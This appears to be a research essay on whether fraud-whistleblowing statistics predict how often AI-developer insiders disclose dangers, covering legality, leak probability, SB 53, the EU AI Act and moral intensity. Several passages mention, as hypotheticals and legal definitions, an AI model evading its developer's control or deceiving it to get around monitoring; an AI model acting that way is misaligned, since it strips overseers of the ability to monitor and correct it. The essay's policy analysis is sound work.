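We can narrow the range by assuming, as a critic of the optimistic argument would, that people report lawful dangers no more often than unlawful ones. That caps the unknown rate for lawful dangers at 30 percent and leaves a range of 6 to 30 percent. But this assumption didn't come from the fraud data, and it is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

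How much the gap matters depends on how many AI dangers are lawful. Still assuming that legality is the only feature that matters, if the proportions were reversed and 80 percent of witnesses saw something unlawful, the possible range would be 24 to 44 percent, and fraud data would be fairly informative. A law like SB 53 increases the unlawful share by making some safety failures illegal.

Medical researchers have the same trouble when a trial leaves out a whole group of patients. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) consider a clinic that wants more of its patients to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. It could text them either an offer of a home test kit or an invitation to a walk-in clinic, and a trial elsewhere had compared the two. To compare methods for handling missing data, they kept only the trial's results for men, although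 57 percent of the clinic's patients are women. Among the men, 53 percent of those offered a kit got tested within six weeks, compared with 21 percent of those invited to walk in.

They compare three ways out, and each has an equivalent for AI:

- The clinic could ask only about its men. A forecaster could likewise ask only about AI dangers that break the law. The answer might be sound, but the researcher's failed test would fall outside it.
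- The clinic could assume that sex makes no difference. This is what someone does with legality when carrying a fraud rate straight over to AI, usually without noticing.
- The clinic could bring in outside knowledge about women, with a range of plausible values to show how uncertain it is. For AI, that means looking for evidence about lawful dangers somewhere other than fraud, such as surveys that ask about several kinds of wrongdoing, or earlier cases in which companies knew about a hazard that no law forbade.

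Zivich and colleagues argue that the third option is the least restrictive, since the other two amount to the same model with the unknown adjustment fixed at exactly zero. The third looks the most speculative because it requires someone to write down guesses, but a forecaster who ignores legality is also making a very confident guess that it doesn't affect the rate.

According to *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024), we can't learn about unmotivated people from an experiment whose participants were all highly motivated, whether or not anyone measured motivation. Fraud datasets have the same problem with legality, which few of them record because every entry would be the same.

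### From one person to at least one

So far this has all been about the rate per person. To turn it into a rate per danger, let p be the chance that a given insider who knows about a danger tells an outsider, and let N be the number of insiders who know. Each of them stays silent with probability 1 − p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one speaks is:

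1 − (1 − p)^N

| Insiders who know (N) | Chance that each one speaks (p) | Average number who speak (N × p) | Chance that at least one speaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 86% |

When p is small, the chance that at least one witness speaks up depends almost entirely on N × p. If there are ten times as many witnesses and each is a tenth as likely to speak up, that chance stays about the same. A company that restricts a test result to a tenth of the people who would otherwise have seen it therefore cuts the chance of a leak about as much as if it had made each of them a tenth as likely to speak up.

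We can't tell from fraud data which row to use. If employees expose one in 20 securities frauds, as a rough estimate suggests, p is about 1 percent if five employees know about a typical fraud and about 0.1 percent if 50 do. Dyck and colleagues thought that several employees usually know, which is not precise enough to choose between these values. So even if we ignored every difference between fraud and AI, the chance that someone warns about a danger known to 200 AI insiders could be 87 percent or 18 percent, depending on which value we used.

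Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from secrets that were exposed. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, which he estimated would have involved 411,000 people, could not have stayed secret for long. His three cases were the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study (in which doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis) and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic tests. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 leaks per million people per year. For 200 insiders, that means a yearly chance of a leak between about 0.08 and 5 percent.

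These estimates could be wrong in either direction. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing the secret, though he says far fewer probably did. He did this deliberately, to be generous to conspiracy theorists, but it makes p look too small. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, notes that Grimes also counted whole workforces as the supposed conspirators, and didn't consider that a small group inside an organisation might keep the secret. But all three of Grimes's cases are secrets that failed, which could make p look too large, as he acknowledges. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, presses this objection hardest, arguing that nobody can work out what fraction of secrets come out because nobody knows how many never have.

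Hagen also questions whether one leak is enough, since people often ignore or disbelieve leaks. Problems can also take years to become public. In the FBI case, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and the public learned of the problems only in 1998.

### When everyone keeps quiet for the same reason

The formula assumes that p stays the same however many people know, but a witness who knows that 199 colleagues saw the same thing may leave it to one of them to speak. *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo et al., 2019) tested this in a laboratory game. When only one participant could blow the whistle, close to 60 percent did. When a second participant could too, and neither stood to gain personally, the share fell to 20 percent. If two people each have a 20 percent chance of speaking, the chance that at least one does is 36 percent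 (1 − 0.8² = 0.36), so adding a witness made exposure less likely.

That need not happen in every group. Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, went back to 80 comparisons from experiments on whether bystanders help a person in need. In 48 of them the person was more likely to get help from a group, and in 32 from a lone bystander. Groups tended to do worse when most people would have helped if they were alone, with the balance tipping at around 80 percent. When few people are willing to act, having more witnesses usually helps, because it improves the odds that one of the willing few is among them. Speaking out about an AI developer is costly and probably belongs in this category. (The participants in the whistleblowing game did worse in pairs even though only 60 percent acted when alone, so the 80 percent is no more than a rough guide.)

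A bigger problem is the assumption that insiders decide independently whether to speak up. Grimes makes this assumption explicit in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021). The assumption would be reasonable if people kept quiet for private reasons, such as a mortgage or shyness. But a doubt the whole team shares, or a secrecy agreement everyone has signed, can silence them all at once.

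Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 insiders know about each danger and that dangers come in two equally common kinds. With one kind, the staff believe the evidence, and each of them has a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider. With the other kind, they all think it is a false alarm, and nobody says anything. The average p is 1 percent, exactly as in the top row of the table. But the chance that at least one person speaks is:

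0.5 × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.49

So the chance is 49 percent, while the simple formula gives 87 percent. Adding more insiders hardly helps. With 2,000 insiders, the simple formula gives almost 100 percent, but the true chance can't exceed 50 percent, because half of the dangers are of the kind that nobody mentions.

It can get much worse. If staff believe the evidence in only one case in ten, and each then has a 10 percent chance of speaking up, the average p is still 1 percent, but the public hears about only 10 percent of the dangers.

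A survey finding that 1 percent of witnesses had told an outsider would be equally consistent with all of these situations. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know which witnesses saw the same incident and in how many incidents no witness spoke up. Neither the federal employee survey nor the ACFE's data provides this information.

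## Illegality

We can't learn from fraud data how often people report harmful but lawful conduct, but a few surveys of government employees cover both lawful and unlawful conduct. A broken law helps a witness in several ways, and some of them may still apply when the danger is lawful.

### What a broken law gives a witness

When conduct is illegal, a witness can have a settled standard for judging it wrong, legal protection, an authority with the power to act, and sometimes a reward or a duty to report.

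The accountant has to show that a supplier was invented, but she doesn't have to persuade anybody that inventing one is wrong. She may not even need to identify the law it breaks. Among US federal employees, a whistleblower who reports theft or false pay claims doesn't have to, because the violations are so obvious, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees* (2010). The researcher has to show that the model failed the test, and then argue that using it anyway would be wrong.

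New technology makes this harder because it can take years to settle whether a new practice is legal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service founded in 1999, when it wasn't clear whether its practices were legal. By the time the courts had decided, new sites were using slightly different technology. Lower courts found these sites legal, and the Supreme Court didn't reverse those rulings until 2005. In 2004, the courts would have disagreed with an employee who reported one of these sites for breaking the law.

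Most American employers can fire people for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and the law usually forbids firing someone for reporting a crime. But before SB 53, the main protection for staff at frontier AI developers was California's general whistleblower statute, which Bullock and Arnold say covers only reports of legal violations. A company could probably have fired someone for reporting a danger that broke no law without facing legal consequences.

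The accountant can call the police, who can seize the firm's records. If no rule covers the researcher's test, an official who believes her may still be unable to act. Ganz and Koch consider an agency that can act to be as important as whistleblower protections.

*Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1993) reports a 1992 survey of federal employees in which witnesses who kept quiet could give several reasons. Fifty-nine percent said they thought nothing would be done, 33 percent said they feared retaliation, and only 10 percent said they thought nothing could be done. Most of the silent witnesses therefore believed that somebody had the power to fix the problem but wouldn't use it. When a danger is lawful, more witnesses may conclude that nobody has that power.

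Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. If nobody has broken the law, there is no penalty to share. Some employees also have a duty to report violations, and their employer can discipline them for staying silent. A researcher who warns about dangerous but legal AI work can't tell angry colleagues that such a duty left her no choice.

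### Minor violations and serious dangers

US law protects federal employees who report a violation of any law, rule or regulation. It also protects those who report a danger to public health or safety, but only if the danger is "substantial and specific", a condition it does not apply to violations.

Oddly, this can protect reports of less dangerous problems but not of more dangerous ones. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides these cases, held that an employee could be protected for reporting that colleagues had cheated on exams in a training course, because a regulation forbade dishonest conduct. It gave no protection to an employee who reported that security guards were short of ammunition, carrying six shotgun shells instead of 25, because it considered the danger speculative.

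A rule can also bring a safety report under the law's protection. An Air Force employee named Wojcicki believed that faulty equipment was exposing him and his co-workers to toxic dust from sandblasting, and he had started coughing up blood. The board held that because a workplace safety regulation applied, the law could protect his report as one about a violation, whether or not the danger was substantial and specific. It also found the danger substantial. Without the regulation, his case would have depended entirely on how the board judged the danger.

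The board acknowledged that someone who simply wants to prevent injuries may find these distinctions very frustrating. Congress has amended the law since 2010, but the law still sets a higher bar for disclosures about dangers.

These rules cover government staff. Federal employees are better off than people at AI companies in one respect, because they can be protected for reporting dangers that break no rule, even if they report them to the press. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Teresa Chambers, a park police chief who had told the media that a parkway had too few officers and that accidents there had increased. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosures in American AI laws because, they say, it would be unprecedented in the country. Chambers's case suggests that it would be unprecedented only for private employers, if at all.

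Safety researchers may also lack legal protection because reporting problems is part of their work. In 2010, the law didn't protect federal employees who reported wrongdoing through normal channels as part of their job. Congress has since softened this rule, but Ganz and Koch warn that state laws still treat such reports inconsistently. If the researcher writes up her failed test and sends it to her manager, her employer could argue that she was only doing her job. She has a stronger claim to protection if she reports it to someone above her manager.

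### Do witnesses report illegal conduct more often?

None of this proves that people report more when a law has been broken. Witnesses may not know the law or care about it.

Near, Rehg, Van Scotter and colleagues (2004), in *Does Type of Wrongdoing Affect the Whistle-Blowing Process?*, surveyed employees of a large military base. People who had seen mismanagement, sexual harassment or unspecified legal violations were significantly more likely to report it than people who had seen stealing, waste, safety problems or discrimination. The data probably come from the same survey as a 2008 paper by the same four researchers. According to that paper's publisher, INFORMS, 3,288 of the military unit's 9,900 employees replied to the survey, and 37 percent of those who replied, about 1,200 people, had seen wrongdoing in the past year.

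People reported stealing less often than mismanagement, even though stealing is illegal and most mismanagement breaks no law. If illegality were the main reason witnesses reported, they should have reported stealing more often. Discrimination is also illegal, and it too is in the less-reported group. A critic of the optimistic argument can still point to the unspecified legal violations, which people reported more, and to waste, which is often lawful and which people reported less.

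The 1992 survey of federal employees gives actual reporting rates. About 2,400 of its 13,432 respondents had seen something illegal or wasteful, and half of them said they had reported the example they considered most serious to someone other than family, friends or co-workers. The last column is a rough classification that the board did not make.

| What the witness saw | Share who reported it | Illegal? |
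|---|---|---|
| Bribes or kickbacks | 78% | Yes |
| Tolerating a danger to public health or safety | 78% | Not necessarily |
| Other serious violation of law or regulation | 59% | Yes |
| Ineligible people receiving funds, goods or services | 56% | Often |
| Stealing federal funds | 53% | Yes |
| Waste from a badly managed programme | 52% | Not necessarily |
| Unfair advantage for a contractor | 46% | Often |
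| Waste from unnecessary or deficient goods | 41% | Not necessarily |
| Stealing federal property | 37% | Yes |
| Using an official position for personal benefit | 35% | Often |

The four clearly illegal categories and the three that need not be illegal both average 57 percent. Each category counts equally in these averages, however many respondents it had. Very few respondents had seen bribery, so the 78 percent for bribes could easily be off by a lot. Still, it is hard to conclude from this table that illegality matters most.

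The figure for dangers is the most interesting one for AI. Witnesses reported dangers more often than "other serious violations", though a critic might assume that people report lawful dangers no more often than unlawful ones. But some of the dangers must have broken safety rules, and the survey didn't ask which. The people who chose this category had also already decided that what they saw was dangerous, so the researcher's colleague, who thinks the test gives false alarms, wouldn't have chosen it. Federal employees also had legal protection for reporting dangers, so the 78 percent doesn't measure how often people report dangers without it.

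Near and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since safety problems were among the things that people at the base reported less. The most likely explanation is that the categories differ. A "safety problem" could be a missing handrail, while "a danger to public health or safety" sounds much worse. That would fit other evidence that seriousness affects reporting. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) studied nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that witnesses were more likely to report wrongdoing when it was serious. In the 1992 survey, people were more likely to report stolen property when it was worth more.

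In *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing*, Somers and Casal (2011) studied management accountants and financial fraud, where nearly everything a witness sees is illegal. They still found that the type of wrongdoing affected whether people reported it, and that the type was related to how serious people thought the wrongdoing was. Legality can't explain much of the difference in reporting, because it hardly varied.

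In a 1983 federal survey, only 20 percent of witnesses who worked in accounting or economics had reported what they saw, compared with 41 percent in the biological, mathematical and physical sciences and 43 percent in medicine and health (U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government*, 1984). The board suggested that a medical technician who sees something life-threatening has a stronger motive to report it than an accountant who sees an illegal transaction. If that is right, the researcher with the failed test may be more likely to report than the accountant with the false invoices, even though only the accountant has seen a crime. However, the comparison rests on 850 people across all the occupations, and nobody checked what the scientists had seen.

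### Protection and rewards

These surveys mostly measure internal reports. In 1992, 36 percent of witnesses told their immediate supervisor, and hardly any told the news media. An employee can tell a supervisor that something looks dangerous without relying on a statute. Laws should matter more to someone considering reporting outside the organization, who needs an official willing to listen and protection if the employer finds out.

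The evidence on whether legal protection increases reporting is mixed. Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978. In the 14 agencies that the board surveyed in both 1980 and 1983, the share of witnesses who reported rose only from 30 to 31 percent. Congress strengthened the law in 1989, and by 1992 the share across the government had reached 50 percent. The board thought the new law might have helped, along with management programmes that encouraged staff to raise problems.

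But 87 percent of the witnesses in 1992 said their agency had never told them about their rights. A law can't do much to encourage people who don't know about it. Witnesses who believed that their rights would help them were no more likely to report than those who didn't, unless they also knew a lot about those rights. Those who knew a lot may have read up on the law after they had already decided to report.

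The evidence on rewards is stronger. When the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board asked all its respondents what would encourage them to report, 96 percent rated a possible danger to people's lives as very important, while only 10 percent rated a cash award that way. Yet Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees revealed a much larger share of corporate frauds in healthcare, where rewards can reach tens of millions of dollars, than in other industries. People may not like to admit that money would influence them, and few of the federal employees were probably imagining sums that large.

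This evidence suggests that illegality by itself does little to make people report internally, and that the seriousness of the harm matters more. Illegality probably does more to encourage external disclosure, because whistleblowers can get legal protection and money for reporting lawbreaking. So if dangerous AI conduct is legal, that will probably reduce insiders' warnings to the public more than their warnings to managers.

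### Which dangers from AI are still lawful?

How much this matters depends on how many AI dangers are lawful, and that number has been falling. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* lists several duties that the California law, in effect since 1 January 2026, imposes besides publishing reports on new models. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks.

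SB 53 protects any employee who reports a violation of the law itself. For reports of a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, LawAI explains, the law protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It isn't clear exactly who that includes. The researcher probably qualifies, since testing for dangerous behaviour is her job, but an engineer who sees the same result while fixing a server may not.

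A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that seems likely to kill 40 people does not meet this standard. By contrast, the board found a substantial danger in the dust that Wojcicki reported, which was harming a handful of people.

The harm must also occur in one of the ways the law lists, such as a model evading its developer's control. The statute, as published by FindLaw, excludes lawful activity by the federal government. An insider who thought a lawful military use of a model might kill thousands of people could not rely on this part of SB 53.

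The list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this increases catastrophic risk. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The exception is sensible, because developers would otherwise have to report every successful test. But the researcher's model misbehaved in that kind of evaluation, so her company has no duty to report the failure as an incident until the model does the same thing in real use.

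*California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the last-minute concessions that introduced some of these limits, restricting protection to select safety staff and to cases of serious harm or extreme risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he couldn't recall the details of why the late amendments were made. Opponents had objected strongly to the protections in earlier drafts.

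Winshell's criticism is fair for lawful dangers but too harsh for violations, which any employee can report. Another late change may matter more in practice. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the amendments removed the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. The state keeps the summaries it receives confidential, so the public has no published assessment to compare with what an insider knows about an unreleased model.

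SB 53 holds developers to their own safety frameworks, so it also rewards companies for promising less. If one developer promises twenty tests and another promises five, staff at the first could report many more violations, though the second may well be the more dangerous company.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's general whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety, and Ganz and Koch recommend it as a model for AI laws. A developer's engineers may therefore be protected for reporting a lawful danger if they work in New York but not if they work in San Francisco. The state's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents from January 2027. It will probably affect insiders mainly by turning some lawful dangers into violations.

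The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious risk may be breaking the law even if it never lies about it. The EU's AI Office has a reporting channel for insiders, which Ganz and Koch call the first in the world to specialise in AI. The Act also set August 2026 as the date from which the EU's whistleblowing directive would protect people who report breaches of the Act.

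The directive requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. These deadlines may help more than they seem to, because many witnesses who stay silent think nothing will happen if they report. But most researchers at the leading American developers work in the United States, and it is less clear what European law can do for someone fired in California by a Californian company.

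The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in the US Congress, would close much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in 2025 with three other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if no one has broken a law. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model. Congress had not passed such a law when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch wrote in 2026 about how to design one well.

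Even this bill would protect only reports made inside the company or to government officials. Bullock and Arnold point out that disclosures to the media would probably remain unprotected, as would reports of highly speculative harms. SB 53 likewise protects people who go to regulators or use internal channels, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Neither measure would do much for an insider who warns the public through a newspaper.

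### The same test result on two dates

Suppose a test at a large California developer shows that its new model can evade the company's control, but the company publishes a report saying it found no sign of this. An engineer outside the safety team has seen both the test results and the report. Does it matter whether the company published the report on 31 December 2025 or 1 January 2026?

The model is equally dangerous on both days, and the engineer has the same evidence and the same financial obligations. On 31 December, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. On 1 January, the company has made a materially false statement about a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. The engineer can now point to a clear standard, and the law protects her even though she isn't on the safety team. The state can also seek a fine, but SB 53 doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of it,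 so she still gets no reward.

If we could run this experiment on a few hundred companies, we could measure how much illegality matters by itself by comparing disclosures on the two days, but nobody has done this. California will publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027, but these can only count the reports that people make, not the engineers who saw something and said nothing.

The experiment also shows a limit of the law, which prohibits the false statement but not the danger itself. Suppose instead that the company publishes the test result and adds that its experts consider it a false alarm. If the experts sincerely believe that, the company has probably broken no law by saying so, and the engineer who thinks they are wrong is back where she was in December. The same is true if the company keeps the model for internal use, says nothing about it in public, and gives the state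 an honest summary.

So disclosure laws make an AI case much more like fraud if the company lies about what it knows, but have much less effect if the company is honest and reckless. Nobody knows which kind of case is more common at AI developers, though a law against lying should make lying rarer. If it does, a larger share of the remaining dangers will come from lawful conduct.

### Misleading investors

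A company that lies about its models may also be deceiving its investors. If our engineer's employer repeats its false statement while selling shares, she may be witnessing securities fraud, which Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied. The prohibition covers private companies too, but a listed company has to keep describing its business and risks to investors, so it has many more opportunities to say something false. Its employees also gain the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

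An engineer who reports to the SEC can receive a share of the money it collects from the company. If the SEC collected $20 million, the engineer could receive between $2 million and $6 million, or roughly four to eleven years of median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. An SEC rule also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency.

However, securities law protects investors, and a danger to the public isn't always a danger to them. A false statement breaks the law only if it concerns something a reasonable investor would care about. A false statement about a model that might cause a disaster probably qualifies, since the disaster could ruin the company, but one about a skipped test that most of the staff consider pointless probably doesn't.

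The SEC awarded only $60 million to whistleblowers in the 2025 financial year, about a third of its annual average since 2012. According to the law firm Debevoise, by March 2026 the commission had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current leadership. The firm still expects more AI whistleblowers, partly because the time limit for bringing fraud cases runs past the end of the present administration.

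Rewards can also change where people go first. A Department of Justice programme pays for information about corporate crime only if the government doesn't already have it. Debevoise warns that this makes employees more likely to go to the department without telling their company. The programme could therefore prompt external disclosures, which are otherwise rare, about dangers that also involve a crime, but it doesn't pay for reports of lawful dangers.

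### Is lawful conduct easier to criticise?

An optimist can reply to the critic that illegality makes fraud harder to report, because reporting it means accusing somebody of a crime. The accused may go to prison, and will fight back. A researcher who warns about dangerous AI only has to say that the company is making a mistake, which people often say at work. She doesn't need to prove that anyone had bad intentions, and her manager can agree with her without admitting wrongdoing.

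Some evidence supports this. Among federal witnesses who kept quiet in 1992, 10 percent said they hadn't wanted to get co-workers or supervisors in trouble. Asked about hypothetical cases, 92 percent of all respondents said they would be likely to report a contractor, but only 69 percent said so about their own supervisor. People dislike accusing those they work with, and criticising a lawful decision is milder than making an accusation. This might also help explain why people at the military base reported mismanagement more often than stealing.

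The reply works well for internal reports and general warnings. A researcher can resign and write that her industry is reckless without accusing anyone of a crime or revealing secrets. But the reply works badly for specific disclosures, because a researcher's employment contract almost certainly forbids her from sharing non-public information about a model with outsiders.

Technology companies often use confidentiality agreements that appear to forbid even legitimate whistleblowing. Bullock and Arnold think that a court might refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but that the threat of a lawsuit could still keep people quiet. The federal bill would stop companies from using contracts to take away the rights it creates. Until Congress passes it, someone who reveals a danger that breaks no law has a weaker defense against such a lawsuit than someone who reveals a crime.

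When the accountant hands over the eleven invoices, the person who faked them is in legal trouble. But if the researcher gives a journalist the results of her failed test, and her company has broken no law, she may be the only one who has broken a legal obligation.

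## Identifiable victims

The second feature the critic points to is an identifiable victim. The accountant can name who lost money to the eleven false invoices, but the researcher's model hasn't hurt anyone yet. If people speak up mainly when they can identify a victim, AI insiders will warn less often than fraud-reporting rates would predict.

A witness may have one of three kinds of victim in mind:

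- A known victim is a particular person or organisation that has already suffered harm, such as the building firm.
- A statistical victim is someone who will suffer harm, though nobody knows who it will be. If a carmaker sells a million cars and the brakes will fail in one of every 100,000, about ten drivers will lose their brakes.
- A possible future victim will exist only if something goes wrong, and perhaps nothing will.

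The researcher is worried about possible future victims. An engineer at the carmaker can tell his boss to expect about ten brake failures, while the researcher can only say that people might get hurt. If her test gave a false alarm, there will be no victims.

### Who loses from a fraud

The victim of occupational fraud is nearly always the employer, so an employee who reports the fraud to a manager is telling the victim and helping it stop the loss.

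In securities fraud, by contrast, a witness inside the company can rarely name a victim at the time, although a lawyer can list the cheated investors years later. Suppose executives exaggerate a company's profits and the share price rises from $40 to $60. Anyone who buys at $60 has overpaid without knowing it. People who bought at $40 feel richer until somebody exposes the fraud and the price collapses, and they may blame the whistleblower for the loss. Many employees own shares too. The managers who could act on an internal report are often the people who committed the fraud.

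So the claim that fraud has identifiable victims is true of stolen money and only half true of deceived investors.

Most of the dangers people fear from AI developers look more like securities fraud in this respect too. The company expects to gain from using a risky model, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders. When the researcher takes her failed test to her manager, she is asking the company to give up faster coding to protect strangers.

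The developer is sometimes the first victim, as the building firm was, for example when lax security lets someone steal its model. Even so, it may not listen to warnings. OpenAI staff reportedly raised worries about security for years.

The most extreme dangers fit neither pattern, because the executives who approved a model could be among the victims if it escaped their company's control and did enormous damage. An AI executive might therefore gain from listening to an employee's warning, whereas a finance director who is committing fraud has nothing to gain from listening to the accountant. This is a fair reason for optimism about internal reports on AI, but it only helps if the executive believes the danger is real.

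### Telling someone who lost or someone who gained

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, used real money to test how much these relationships matter. In their first experiment, five participants each started with 100 points, worth five euro cents a point. One of them could leave things as they were or choose a split that raised his own total and a second player's to 120, cut a third player's to 60, and left the other two at 100. One of the two unaffected players didn't learn of the choice unless another player paid six points to tell her. She could then take points away from the player who had made the choice.

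With no reward for reporting, 71 percent of the players who lost money were willing to report, compared with 18 percent of those who were unaffected and 12 percent of those who gained.

A second experiment added two players, so that the person receiving the report could be someone who had lost, someone who had gained or someone unaffected. These are the shares of witnesses willing to report:

| | Recipient lost money | Recipient unaffected | Recipient gained money |
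|---|---|---|---|
| Witness lost money | 76% | 44% | 41% |
| Witness unaffected | 29% | 22% | 18% |
| Witness gained money | 18% | 19% | 12% |

Every witness in the table knew which players had lost and how much. The victims were equally identifiable throughout, yet reporting rates ranged from 12 to 76 percent.

The accountant, who has lost nothing herself and reports to a firm that has, matches the version of the experiment in which 29 percent of witnesses reported. A researcher who owns company stock and reports to a manager who also gains from the model matches the version in which 12 percent did, which would make her less than half as likely to speak as the accountant. But each version had only 17 or 18 groups, so the difference is about five people against two. The recipient's position made a statistically significant difference only for witnesses who had lost money themselves. Reporting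 also cost 30 cents, and nobody risked their career.

The results were clearer for the recipients. Those who had lost money took an average of 73 points from the wrongdoer, those who were unaffected took 62, and those who had gained took only 8. Reporting to someone who had gained achieved very little, and the witnesses partly expected this. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring also had no success with people who wanted the models released on time.

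However, 78 percent of witnesses who had gained were willing to report when offered a reward of 50 points. Some people will even pay to report on behalf of strangers. In a laboratory experiment by Bartuli, Djawadi and Fahr (2016), 88 of 111 managers misused money meant for donations. Reporting a manager cost both the manager and the employee money, but 33 employees still did it, more than a third of those whose manager had misused the funds.

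### Evidence from actual and hypothetical frauds

If the relation between victim and recipient matters, people should report theft from their employer more readily than false accounts that make the employer look good. The evidence mostly supports this. *The Effects of Contextual and Wrongdoing Attributes on Organizational Employees' Whistleblowing Intentions* (Robinson, Robertson and Curtis, 2012), an experiment with professionals, found that people were less likely to say they would report financial statement fraud than theft. *Does Type of Fraudulent Act Have an Impact On Whistleblowing Intention?* (Putri, 2018) cites a 2009 study by Kaplan and colleagues with the same result. But *Are not-for-profit employees more willing (or likely) to be whistleblowers?*, an experiment on 107 people with a bookkeeping or accounting background, found no significant difference between types of fraud.

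Even where reporting rates differ, who the victim is may not be the reason. Putri attributes the difference to people seeing theft as more serious. Theft is also easier to recognise, and the thief is often less powerful than the executive who signs the accounts.

The large frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied have the same problem. Employees revealed an unusually large share of the frauds in healthcare, where the US government is often the victim and also receives the report. Whistleblowers there are telling the victim, just as the accountant is. But the government also pays them rewards, and there are too few cases to tell whether the rewards or reporting to the victim explains the large share.

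People who distrust one recipient of a report can also choose another. In the ACFE's data, those who suspected an executive more often went straight to the police or a regulator. So when an AI developer's leaders stand to gain from the danger, we should probably expect fewer reports overall, with a larger share going outside the company.

### Moral intensity

In 1991, the management professor Thomas Jones published the most influential theory of why some wrongs move people more than others. Victims are only part of his explanation. According to Moores, Smith and Limayem (2018), in *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, Jones was dissatisfied with existing models of ethical decisions because they couldn't distinguish releasing a dangerous product from stealing office supplies. He proposed "moral intensity", which has six components and measures how strongly a situation itself calls for a moral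 response.

The table places three cases on each scale: the eleven invoices, a listed company that inflates its profits, and a developer that uses a model after it failed a safety test. The placements are rough, and someone more worried about AI, or less worried, would change the last column.

| Component | Invoice fraud | Accounting fraud | Risky AI deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences: the total harm | Modest | Large | Anything from none to catastrophic |
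| Social consensus: how far people agree that the act is wrong | Nearly complete | High | Low, even within the team |
| Probability of effect: the chance that the act happens and does harm | Certain | High | Unknown |
| Temporal immediacy: how soon the harm comes | It has already happened | Months or years | Unknown |
| Proximity: how close the witness feels to the victims | Close | Distant, unless colleagues own shares | Mostly distant, but the witness could be a victim |
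| Concentration of effect: how few people bear a given amount of harm | One firm | Thousands of investors | Anything from one user to everybody |

Concentration can give counterintuitive results. The theory assigns a higher moral intensity to stealing $100,000 from one person than to stealing $1 from each of 100,000 people because the harm is more concentrated, although the total loss is the same.

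Of the six, proximity and concentration come closest to having an identifiable victim, since victims who are nearby or few are easier to name, though neither is quite the same. If the critic is right about victims, these two should strongly affect what people do.

Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, reviewed 125 papers that tested how the six components of moral intensity relate to ethical awareness, judgment, intention and behaviour. Only magnitude and social consensus had a consistent positive association. Immediacy, probability and concentration had a moderate one, and proximity a weak one. This ranks the components by how reliably studies find a link, not by how large the link is, and most ethical decisions aren't about whether to report somebody. Still, the review suggests that the critic has a better case on expert agreement than on victims, and that magnitude could help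 the optimist if insiders believe that many lives are at stake.

Moores and colleagues object to this kind of ranking. They argue that Jones meant moral intensity as a single thing, so testing its parts separately contradicts his definition. If they are right, we can't rate the AI case lower just because it lacks a nearby victim, since a witness may respond to the situation as a whole. A very large possible harm might make up for the victims' distance.

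### Moral intensity and the decision to report

In *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people intend to report wrongdoing. All 14 that examined severity found that people were more willing to report more severe wrongs. Six of the seven on moral intensity found a positive relationship with intention to report, and the seventh found a partial one.

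The moral intensity count is less useful than it looks because the review defines moral intensity as the strength of a person's morals, whereas Jones used the term for a property of the situation. A finding that principled people report more doesn't show whether a nearby victim makes any difference.

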